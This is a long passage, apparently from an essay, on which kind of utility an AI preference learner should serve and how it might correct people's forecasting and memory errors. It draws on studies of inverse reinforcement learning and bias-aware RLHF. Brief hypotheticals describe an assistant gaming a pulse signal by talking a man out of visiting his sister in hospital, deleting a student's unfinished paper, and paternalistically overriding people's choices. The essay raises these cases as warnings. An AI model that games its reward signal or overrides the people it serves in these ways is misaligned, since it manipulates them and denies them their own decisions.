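so reports correlate about .71 with it. The same calculation gives .57 for the pulse and .42 for the face.

This shows how well each measure tracks the shared quantity, but not that the quantity is pleasure. If excitement affects all three measures, the quantity may be partly excitement. Its direction is also unknown, because the correlations between the measures would be the same if all three correlations with the quantity had the opposite sign. So Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image appears here too. Ruling it out requires an assumption that almost everyone would accept, such as that people gasp at electric shocks because the shocks hurt.

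Total utility also requires a zero point, and a resting heart rate doesn't always mean that a moment feels neutral. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can recognise neutral feelings much as they can recognise when something feels neither hot nor cold. If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neutral despite the different temperatures. So a learner could ask people when they feel neither good nor bad, and use the readings from those moments as its zero.

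### What a calibrated signal can add

Once a learner has calibrated a signal against reports made during an experience, it can estimate feelings when people can't answer a prompt. In the spring-break study, the prompts stopped for most students by midnight, but a wristband could have kept recording. A continuous signal also shows how long each good or bad stretch lasted, so the learner can add up instant utility without relying on memories that neglect duration.

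This works only if the learner calibrates and reads the signal at the right time. Kahneman and colleagues note that researchers can also measure remembered utility by recording people's bodily responses to reminders of a past event. A pulse reading taken while a patient looks at the hospital where she had a colonoscopy would reflect how she remembers the procedure. Similarly, if the learner calibrates a signal on ratings made after each episode, its estimates can reproduce the peak-end rule.

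Bodily signals can be harder to fake than ratings, though facial expressions are fairly easy to control. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a machine is adapting to their reactions may change them on purpose. The machine could also learn to improve the signal without improving the person's life, like the car that kept its imagined driver calm by hardly moving. An assistant rewarded for keeping a man's pulse steady could learn to talk him out of a stressful visit to his sister in hospital.

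### Legal limits

Bodily signals also raise questions of consent, because a camera can record the reactions of people who never agreed to give feedback. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from bodily data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about whether such systems are reliable, can tell one emotion from another, and work across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues identified much the same weaknesses.

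The ban remains in force after a revision of the Act that received final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The revision delays some of the Act's other requirements and adds restrictions on uses such as sexual deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from the research project ALFIE. The law's main provisions stay in place, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

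Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Its definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. A company can't use a camera to find out whether its staff enjoy their meetings, but the ban wouldn't apply to a sensor that measured only how much pain someone felt with a hand in cold water.

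## Which utility should a learner aim for?

Even perfect measurements of people's feelings wouldn't show how much weight a learner should give them. Any gap between decision utility and experienced utility is an error if the learner's job is to make people feel as good as possible, but there may be nothing to correct if its job is to help people get what they want.

Suppose a woman took two week-long holidays, one walking between mountain huts and one at the beach, and was awake for 100 hours of each. Her phone prompted her at random moments to rate how she felt from −5 to 5.

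| | Mountains | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Average feeling | −0.5 | 1 |
| Total for the week (point-hours) | −50 | 100 |
| Her rating a month later (out of 10) | 9 | 6 |

In the mountains she was cold, tired and blistered for 90 hours, averaging −1, and elated for the other 10, averaging 4. She now treasures the trip and would book it again. An assistant has to decide which kind of holiday to arrange for her next year.

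### How the week felt

The beach has 150 point-hours more total utility for the week. The argument for using total utility is that the tired hours really happened, and memory gives them too little weight because it neglects duration. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the same neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. They remember intense pleasure and mild pain, with little regard for how long each lasted.

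Kahneman and colleagues limited this standard to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility relevant, though they thought the set of such cases was "certainly not empty". Read (2024) suggests two tests for whether a case belongs in that set.

One test is *comprehensiveness*, or whether the measurement captures everything the person feels. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. If the phone asks the woman how she feels on a steep path, she may mention her legs but not her relief at being away from work.

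The other test is *personal independence*. An episode passes if it could be part of any life without changing how the rest of that life feels. The mountain holiday fails. Suppose she spends an hour a month looking at photographs of the trip or telling stories about it, and each of these hours feels 3 points better than it otherwise would. After 50 months she has gained 150 point-hours, enough to bring the mountains' total utility level with the beach's. The beach therefore has the higher total if the assistant counts only the week, but the mountains do if it counts the next five years.

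Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by letting an episode include the later memories. Read replies that some effects will always fall outside the episode unless it covers a whole life. He couldn't think of any episode that passes the test, and tentatively concludes that there may be very few suitable cases, or none.

This seems stricter than a learner needs. To rank two episodes, a learner can ignore any later effects that are too small to reverse the order. The later effects of a minute and a half in cold water are very likely that small. Those of the holidays are not, but the assistant could ask the woman how often she thinks about each trip and how it feels when she does.

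Read also doubts that even a perfect measurement would always capture what matters. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, struggled all his life without reward. He may have felt worse than people with unremarkable lives but still have preferred his own life to theirs.

In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) questions two of the axioms behind total utility. One implies that the order of moments doesn't matter. In his example, John gets a utility of 6 from a football match and 7 from a beer afterwards, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he gets 5 from the beer and −3 from running around on a full stomach, for a total of 2. The example doesn't contradict the axiom, because the axiom applies to feelings that already include the effects of order.

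Mitrouchev's objection to weighting all times equally is harder to answer. The woman might think that her hours on the summits deserve more weight than her other hours, even though the ratings already reflect how good those hours felt. If she weights them five times as heavily, the mountain total becomes 5 × 40 − 90 = 110, more than the beach's 100.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such weights need a reason behind them. He imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and thought him plainly irrational. Mitrouchev asks whether people always need a reason. The woman may have one, since she could say that reaching the summits was the point of the trip. But the assistant can't learn that from her ratings of how each hour felt.

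### How she looks back on it

Kahneman himself came to doubt that people want to maximise total utility. In a 2018 interview with the newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had become convinced that "people don't want to be happy" in the sense of enjoying each moment. He thought they cared much more about being satisfied with their lives as they remember them.

Kahneman had earlier described each person as having an experiencing self and a remembering self. As Read recounts, a man told Kahneman that a screech at the end of a recording had ruined the whole experience of a beautiful symphony. Kahneman thought the screech had ruined only the memory, because the man had already enjoyed most of the music. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the two selves in *Human Compatible* (2019), because a machine designed to satisfy people's preferences may have to decide which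 self to serve.

Judged by the remembering self, the woman should go back to the mountains. Kahneman and Sugden compared memory to a photograph album rather than a home movie, and suggested that someone could see life as building up good memories. Mitrouchev thinks people choose holidays this way, and that this could explain why they buy souvenirs.

Part of this argument fits with aiming for experienced utility, because the woman's enjoyment of her photographs already counts towards e. Read distinguishes this enjoyment from her judgement of how good the trip was. The two targets differ when she judges the trip favourably but rarely thinks about it.

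Aiming for the judgement has unattractive consequences. Mitrouchev considers a patient who has had a short colonoscopy and a longer one that involved more pain in total but left a better memory. He is willing to say that a planner should repeat the longer one. An assistant that aimed for the judgement could also make up for six miserable days by arranging an excellent seventh day.

Kahneman's remark is also about what people want, so it supports serving the remembering self only if people should get what they want. In that case, the assistant could aim directly for what she wants. People also want things that are neither feelings nor memories.

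### What she would choose if she knew

Hausman (2010) argues in *Hedonism and welfare economics* that economists should keep measuring welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. He thinks "happiness" is too ambiguous to replace preferences, and that the objections to equating happiness with welfare are too serious. He also rejects Kahneman's idea of "objective happiness", the sum of momentary feelings.

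The best-known objection of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that we have reasons not to plug in, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. The woman may want to have crossed the mountains on foot, in which case a drug that gave her the same feelings and memories at home wouldn't satisfy her.

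According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Hausman's later book treats preferences as a good guide only when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. The assistant could apply this test by showing the woman her ratings from both holidays, including the 90 bad hours, and letting her choose. If she still picks the mountains, the gap between d and e is not an error.

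It is hard to say, though, when a preference is well informed. Projection bias may make her underestimate how bad the cold will be if she reads her ratings in a warm kitchen, or exaggerate it if she reads them while shivering at a bus stop. Deciding which of these choices is undistorted requires a further assumption.

### Choices without demonstrable mistakes

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes. Bernheim (2016) points out that this is circular. He proposes that a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

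- The person misunderstood the options or what they would lead to, in a way that conflicts with information she had.
- She would have chosen a different available option in a setting where she didn't misunderstand.

Bernheim gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, see nothing coming and step in front of a bus. They know that traffic comes from the right, and when they look both ways, they wait. An observer can therefore call the step a mistake without a theory of what pedestrians really want.

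Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If the woman says on the third day that she wishes she had gone to the beach, she may see things differently from when she booked. But if she says she had forgotten that walkers carry their own luggage and would otherwise have chosen the beach, that is evidence of a mistake.

Bernheim and two colleagues used this definition to study financial decisions. They compared how much people would pay for two investments that are worth almost the same but described differently. One is $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days, which comes to $23.97, and the other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Suppose a man will pay up to $12 for the first and $16 for the second, and fails a test on compound interest. The researchers would conclude that he undervalues the first investment and could lose up to $4 by turning it down. They don't need to know how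 patient he is or why he chooses as he does.

The choices that remain may still conflict. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, and understands the question every time, Bernheim and Rangel conclude only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Bernheim says the advantage of this approach is that it needs no untestable assumptions about the objectives behind people's choices.

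The drawback is that the rule may often give no answer. If the woman picks the mountains on Sunday mornings and the beach after a hard day at work, the rule doesn't rank them. Such cases become more common as the number of observed choices grows, as Ferreira notes in *Which choices merit deference?*, so more data can leave the assistant with less guidance.

Bernheim argues for relying on choices rather than reports of feelings because people usually have no overall sensation of well-being to report. A man may be worried about money, pleased with his wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, and he weighs these against each other only when he has to make a choice or answer a question. Someone choosing on his behalf has to do the same weighing, so the relevant weights are those in the man's own choices. If so, the extra weight on the summit hours should also come from choices.

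Bernheim also doubts that people use happiness scales consistently. Patients who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as other people, yet many would pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim suspects that they rate their happiness against a new idea of what is normal. Someone who trusted the ratings would say that the patients overestimate how much a reversal would help. These findings don't show which explanation is right.

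His definition of a mistake also depends on what a person is trying to achieve. Suppose the woman books the mountains because she remembers the week as feeling better than it did. If she wants a week that feels good, she has misunderstood what the booking will lead to and may be making a mistake. Her faulty memory doesn't matter if she wants a week to be proud of. The assistant would have to ask her which she wants.

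### Choices she would confirm

Ferreira proposes asking people which of their past choices they stand by. A choice is *confirmed* if, when her welfare is evaluated, the person would want herself to make it again in the same situation. This is different from predicting what she would do. People's answers to the two questions differed 28 percent of the time in one set of hypothetical decisions by Benjamin and colleagues. Confirming a choice also differs from rating it in hindsight, because the person judges the choice itself rather than how well things turned out.

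Ferreira argues that confirmed choices respect people's own judgement better than consistent or carefully considered choices do. Someone who has given up meat for moral reasons wouldn't want an assistant to count the pork chops she used to order. A person who always has the same breakfast may never have thought about that choice, but may still be happy for an assistant to take it into account.

If a person doesn't confirm a choice, Ferreira doesn't conclude that the alternative was better. Just over half of smokers in Great Britain have said they want to quit, and many of them keep buying cigarettes. Ferreira considers it unclear whether smoking is better or worse for them, and recommends offering them free help rather than banning cigarettes.

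A person's answer can depend heavily on when someone asks. If the assistant asks on the fourth day, in the rain, the woman may say she would never do this again, though a month later she says she would. Ferreira accepts that confirmed choices are most reliable for the time when people answer, and that present feelings can distort their views about the future.

People can also confirm choices that rest on memory errors. Most of the cold-water students would probably have confirmed their choice of the longer trial. Ferreira suggests improving people's answers by giving them relevant information, asking the question in several ways and reminding them of later consequences. Some students might have changed their minds if they had seen the dial readings. These steps bring his proposal close to informed preference, but he lets each person decide which of her choices should count.

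### If there is no true preference to find

Hausman's approach assumes that the woman would have some definite preference if she reasoned well. Infante and colleagues think economists often assume this without good reason. They say these economists picture each person as having an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. To find someone's true preferences, these economists try to work out what the inner agent would choose.

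One of their examples is that people who own a coffee mug value it more than others do. The gap seems irrational, but that doesn't show whether the owners value the mug too much or the others value it too little.

They also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but that knowledge may not settle how to weigh enjoyment against health. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is more prominent without an error of reasoning. Joe would then have no hidden preference for a learner to discover.

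Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't reveal what a person wants, even if there is a fact about it. Infante and colleagues go further and suggest that sometimes there is no such fact. If the woman picks the mountains when the brochure opens with a summit and the beach when it opens with a sunset, she may not prefer either one. There would still be a fact about how each week felt, so their argument is a stronger objection to informed preference than to experienced utility.

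Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that some cases are clear. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they also acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search for purified preferences against them. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how her mind produces them. On this account, economists can correct inconsistent preferences without assuming an inner agent. But there may be several ways to make someone's preferences consistent. The woman could always prefer the mountains or always prefer the beach.

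Sugden's alternative is to stop judging outcomes by hidden preferences. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to base economics on *contractarianism*, which looks for arrangements people could agree to for their mutual benefit. Ferreira notes that Sugden values people's opportunities to act as they want. An assistant following this approach would offer both holidays and let the woman decide.

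But it would still have to put one of them first, and the order may affect her choice. Having more opportunities also doesn't always make people happier, as Kőszegi and Rabin's example of cake and death shows.

Each target requires different data, and an assumption that the data can't supply:

| Target | Data that would identify it | Assumption still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility | Reports of feelings during each episode and whenever it affects later life | Only feelings count, all times count equally, and the rating scale has a fixed zero and equal steps |
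| Remembered utility | Overall ratings after each episode | The later judgement matters even when it neglects duration, and the rating comes at the right time |
| Informed preference | Choices made after accurate information about how each option feels and what it leads to | A standard for when a preference is informed and undistorted, and a definite preference that meets it |
| Choices without demonstrable mistakes | Choices under many descriptions, with tests of what the person understood | What the person is trying to achieve, and which differences between situations don't matter to her |
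| Confirmed choices | Past choices, and answers about which ones the person would want to repeat | The answers are honest and informed, and come at the right time |
| Opportunity to choose | A record of which options the person could have taken | Having an option is valuable even if the person would be happier without it |

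## Should a learner model forecasting and memory errors explicitly?

A learner may aim for experienced utility when most of its data are forecasts, memories and choices that contain errors. It could ignore the errors, assume a fixed model of them, learn a model of them from data, use several models at once, or change how it gathers feedback to reduce them. A wrong correction can do as much harm as ignoring the errors.

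### Correcting too much or too little

A man expects to rate his enjoyment of a concert 8 out of 10 and of a swim 6. He is right about the swim but overrates the concert by 1 point, so he would actually rate it 7. His assistant assumes that people overrate concerts by 3 points, so it lowers his forecast to 5 and books the swim. He ends up 1 point worse off than if the assistant had relied on his own forecasts.

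If he really overrates the concert by 3, it will feel like a 5. The same correction is then right, and trusting him leaves him one point worse off.

| | He overrates A by 1 | He overrates A by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | A 7, B 6 | A 5, B 6 |
| Assistant ignores the error | Picks A, loses nothing | Picks A, loses 1 |
| Assistant subtracts 3 from A | Picks B, loses 1 | Picks B, loses nothing |

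His forecasting errors change his choice only if they differ between the options by more than 2, the gap between his forecasts. If he overrates both options by 3, their true values are 5 and 3, and correcting only the forecast for A would lead him to choose B and lose 2 points.

Suppose the assistant assigns probability q to the larger error and 1 − q to the smaller one. The concert is then worth 7 − 2q on average and the swim is worth 6, so the assistant should go against his forecast only if q is greater than 1/2. To estimate q, it needs to know how large and how regular people's errors are.

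### How regular are forecasting errors?

People overestimate the effect of future events on their feelings more often than they underestimate it, according to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), who call this the *impact bias*. But addicts who have just injected heroin, for example, underestimate how much they will crave it later. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists biases in opposite directions. People tend to expect stronger reactions than they have, but also to believe that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now. A learner that knows only that people forecast badly therefore can't correct a forecast, because it can't tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

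Some of the measured error may come from how researchers ask the questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. When the time comes, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that most people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the result. They tested this with 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. The students overestimated their reactions when the later question was about their feelings in general, but were much more accurate when it was about the result.

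Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, but the size of the error depended on the later question:

| Question about actual feelings | Right after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

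Only the 0.80 differed significantly from zero. The 0.37 is not negligible, though, and it comes from few studies.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many contrary studies, misclassified others and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. One entry does look odd, because the meta-analysis gives the spring-break study an effect of zero although those students predicted stronger feelings than they reported during the trip. Levine's team later showed that the overall pattern held after the exclusions and recoding that the critics recommended.

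Even if Levine and colleagues are right, a learner that aims for total utility can't treat a predicted feeling as an average. Suppose a woman correctly predicts that a new kitchen will make her feel 3 points better whenever she thinks about it, and she thinks about it for 5 percent of her waking hours. The kitchen then raises her average feeling by only 0.15 points. A learner that took 3 as the average increase would be wrong by a factor of 20, and subtracting a standard amount wouldn't help much. It would do better to ask how often she expects to think about the kitchen.

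A standard amount would also be hard to choose. In the meta-analysis, even studies that asked about general feelings after a delay had results ranging from an underestimate of 0.46 standard deviations to an overestimate of 2.15.

People's forecasts of their feelings are more reliable for ranking people than for predicting how strongly each person will feel. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling's reanalysis of raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants. People were often wrong about how strongly they would feel, but those who expected to feel worse than others tended to feel worse.

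This comparison is between people, while an assistant usually has to compare options for one person. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* is more relevant. In one study, 209 people forecast their feelings for the next day throughout a week, and in another, 69 people forecast their reactions to an upcoming unpleasant event each day for two weeks. They could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, although they sometimes slightly misjudged how good or bad they would feel. A learner that only ranks ordinary options may therefore do well enough by trusting people's forecasts, but rare decisions, such as whether to emigrate, could be different.

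### How regular are memory errors?

The most regular memory error is duration neglect. Across 174 effect sizes, Alaybek and colleagues found that how long an experience lasted had almost no effect on people's overall evaluations of it. The peak-end average correlated .58 with these evaluations, leaving about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the average of all moments did about as well.

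If ratings follow people's average feelings, a learner can correct for duration neglect by weighting each rating by the episode's length, as in day reconstruction. But if ratings follow the peak-end rule, even a perfect model of the error isn't enough to recover the total. Suppose a man takes two one-hour walks, each with a best moment of 8 and a final moment of 4, so he rates both at 6. Nearly all the other moments are 7s on one walk and 2s on the other, so the totals are about 7 and 2 point-hours. The learner can't work out this difference from the ratings, so it would have to ask him how he feels during each walk.

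Asking people a better question might also reduce the error. Levine and colleagues cite Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), who argued that people neglect duration partly because they think the researcher wants to know how good the experience was on average. When the experimenters made people less likely to interpret the question this way, they paid more attention to duration.

### Inferring preferences and errors together

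Machine learning researchers have mostly studied errors in planning rather than in forecasting feelings, but they face the same choice of policies. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that considers many explanations of a person's choices, each combining what she wants, what she believes, how randomly she chooses and how she discounts the future.

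In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A learner that assumed she was a noisy but consistent planner would have to explain this route as chance. Evans and colleagues also allow for *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a person divides any utility that is d steps away by 1 + kd. Here are some made-up values with k = 1:

| | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
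|---|---|---|
| Utility on arrival | 10 | 4 |
| Utility one step later | −2 | 8 |
| Total without discounting | 8 | 12 |
| Value at the start, 8 and 10 steps away | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Value at the doughnut shop, 0 and 2 steps away | 9.00 | 3.33 |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would change her mind at the doughnut shop, so she takes a longer route to the café.

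The learner starts by treating a wide range of values as equally likely. It calculates how probable the observed route would be under each combination of values, then raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the route best. Beth may have taken the detour to avoid temptation, or because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The learner keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

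To see whether people reason this way, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three trips by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The learner inferred a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people thought this person did. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The people were close to evenly split, and the paper's 95 percent margin of 7 points for their answers should be about 14 with 50 people. The person in the example was imaginary, so the agreement doesn't show that either the learner or the people were right.

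People's explanations depended on what they already knew. Those who had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker was well informed found temptation the most plausible explanation. Those without this background mostly wrote that he had a false belief or liked the place where he ended up. The learner also rated these explanations above temptation, so it could allow for temptation without inferring it in every case.

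Considering several models helps only if one of them is roughly right. When two models predict the same choices, observing more choices won't change their relative probabilities, so the learner's conclusion depends on the probabilities it assigned them at the start.

### Learning the errors from behaviour

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate the risk of a fixed error model with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes all errors come from hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. They add that we wouldn't want an assistant to act on this conclusion by deleting the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

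They tried to learn the behavioural model instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They then add one of two further assumptions:

- The person's planning is close to optimal.
- The learner already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Their method trains a neural network to predict a person's moves from a map and the rewards on it. To infer unknown rewards, the learner keeps the network fixed and adjusts its reward estimates until the predicted moves match the real ones. If the rewards in some tasks are known, the learner trains the network on those tasks first. Otherwise it starts with a network that imitates an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the reward estimates together. Without that starting point, the inferred rewards were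 almost useless.

The researchers tested the method on random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. They simulated demonstrators who were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, along with noisy versions of each. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards. The learned network had known rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations.

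| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal, exact planner | Assumed optimal, neural network | Learned neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 86.4% | 91.1% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Noisy naive | 47.7% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Noisy overconfident | 8.7% | 7.0% | 79.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 67.0% | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the errors helped, but that replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural network reduced accuracy by much more than learning improved it. That holds for the optimal demonstrator, where using the network lowered the score by about 11 percentage points, but the full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner scored below 50 percent for four of the six noisy demonstrators because it treated their random moves as deliberate, and the learned network did better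 on average. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the researchers didn't test one.

The method would be harder to apply to feelings. Instead of tasks with known rewards, the learner would need episodes whose experienced utility it already knew, so it would need reports of feelings before it could learn anything about forecasting or memory errors.

### When biased behaviour is more informative

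If a person always picks the better of two options, her choices reveal which one is better but not by how much. Noisy choices that follow a softmax model also carry information about the size of the difference, because she makes fewer mistakes when it is large.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that systematic biases can help in a similar way. In one simulation, a driver had one of four sets of preferences about things like speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever her preferences, but one who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted driver removed half of the learner's uncertainty about her preferences, compared with less than 1 percent for the far-sighted one.

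The researchers also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds, including a version of duration neglect in which people plan for the best single moment instead of the total over time. Seven of the eight, at some strength, let the learner infer more than it could from a perfectly rational person.

In those tests the learner was given the exact bias. When it instead assumed that biased people made only random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. But when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, it usually still did much better than when it assumed only random errors.

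### How far a wrong model misleads

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the behavioural model relate in general to errors in the inferred rewards. When actions can vary continuously, the inferred rewards can, in the worst case, be badly wrong even though the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. Such a person is possible for any set of observations, but they would have to behave oddly at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe, which seems unlikely.

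They also prove a more hopeful result. Write θ for the numbers that describe the person's true rewards, θ′ for the learner's estimate, and D for the average gap between how the person behaves and how the model says someone with those rewards would behave (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then, on average,

(θ′ − θ)² ≤ (2/c)·D,

where c is a positive constant. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. The proof requires behaviour to respond smoothly and consistently to rewards. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla.

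Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. The learner's estimates improved steadily as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real players.

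This is good evidence that better models help, but it doesn't show a learner which model of people's feelings is better. Calculating D requires knowing the true rewards. The researchers knew where the landing pad was, and their proof assumes that unlimited data of the right kind would identify the rewards. In the cold-water experiment, we would expect the same choices whether the students were right or their memories misled them.

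*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which wrong models of how people choose still lead to the right answer with unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect choices is guaranteed the right answer only if that assumption is true. One that uses the softmax will still find the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. To rank all possible behaviours correctly, it can be wrong only about β. None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to.

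A learner that only needs to identify the best option can ignore errors that make people less consistent, but not errors that make the worse option more popular, as in the cold-water experiment.

### Using language models to detect errors

More recent work uses a language model to decide which human judgements contain errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a known bias explains the rater's choice, and the learner then sets

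β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 90 percent likely to reflect a bias gets a β of 0.02, while one that is 10 percent likely gets 0.98.

The method mostly ignores suspicious choices, rather than reversing them, and learns from the rest. If three raters make a biased choice and one doesn't, the three have a combined weight of about 0.05 and the fourth has a weight of 0.98. If every rater made the same mistake, the method would have almost nothing left to learn from.

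Horter and colleagues tested this on questions covering 29 biases, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training, 1.8 percent after ordinary training with a fixed β, and 67.6 percent after training with the new method.

The results depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The method improved the results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by one point at most for the four it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy. The judge was a small model, and stronger models may do much better, since GPT-5.2 was 98 percent accurate on a different set of questions.

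But these questions had correct answers, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse verdicts that pointed the wrong way. Examples of people overrating a holiday would be harder to label. The raters were also simulated, so the experiment can't show how often the judge would wrongly discount a real person's considered choice.

Another option is to have a language model imitate people's errors, so that a learner can study them cheaply. Liang and colleagues used simulated customers and raters this way when they trained chatbots with hindsight. But a language model can make humanlike mistakes for different reasons than people do. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that in tasks where people learn about options by trying them, models' overall choices resembled people's, but the models relied much more on recent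 results. A correction for human errors based on such a simulation could fail when the situation changes.

Language models may also copy people's errors instead of correcting them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models wrongly infer people's preferences from behaviour, and imitate biases even when a text explicitly describes them as biases. If so, a model asked what a person really wants may give the biased choice.

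### When to correct a person's judgement

An explicit correction is easiest to justify when the error has a known direction, has been measured in similar situations, and is large enough to change the decision. Duration neglect often meets these criteria, and so does projection bias when a hungry person orders food for a time when she will be full. The general tendency to overestimate how strongly one will feel usually doesn't, because its size varies so much and may be similar for all the options in a given choice.

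When the assistant is unsure, it can often do better by asking. Suppose it thinks the man is equally likely to overrate concerts by 1 or by 3. Whether it picks the concert or the swim, he can expect a 6. If it knew which error he makes, it would pick the concert when that was worth 7 and the swim otherwise, for an average of 6.5. The information is worth half a point for a single evening, and more if he often goes to concerts. The assistant could get this information by asking him how he feels during the next concert.

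Trusting his forecast also makes a mistake easier to discover. If the assistant books the concert and he reports a 5, it learns that his forecast was too high. If it books the swim, he reports a 6 as expected, and nobody finds out that the concert would have been a 7. An assistant can therefore overcorrect for years without seeing evidence against its model.

Overriding someone may also be bad in itself. Suppose that going against the man's forecast when it ranked the options correctly costs him a further c points, because he resents it or loses confidence in his own judgement. The assistant should then override him only if

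q > (1 + c) / (2 + c).

With c = 0 this is a half, as before. With c = 1 it is two-thirds, and with c = 4 it is five-sixths.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's preferences only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That limits the risk, but a bias that is common in experiments may not explain a particular person's choice. The man who visits his sister in hospital expects to enjoy an evening at home more, and a learner that always treated choosing the less enjoyable option as an error would keep him at home.

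An assistant could leave the booking alone and tell the man that he expected an 8 from each of his last three concerts but afterwards rated them about a 5. He might then choose the swim, or he might explain that a friend is playing in the band, which no model of his forecasting errors would have included.
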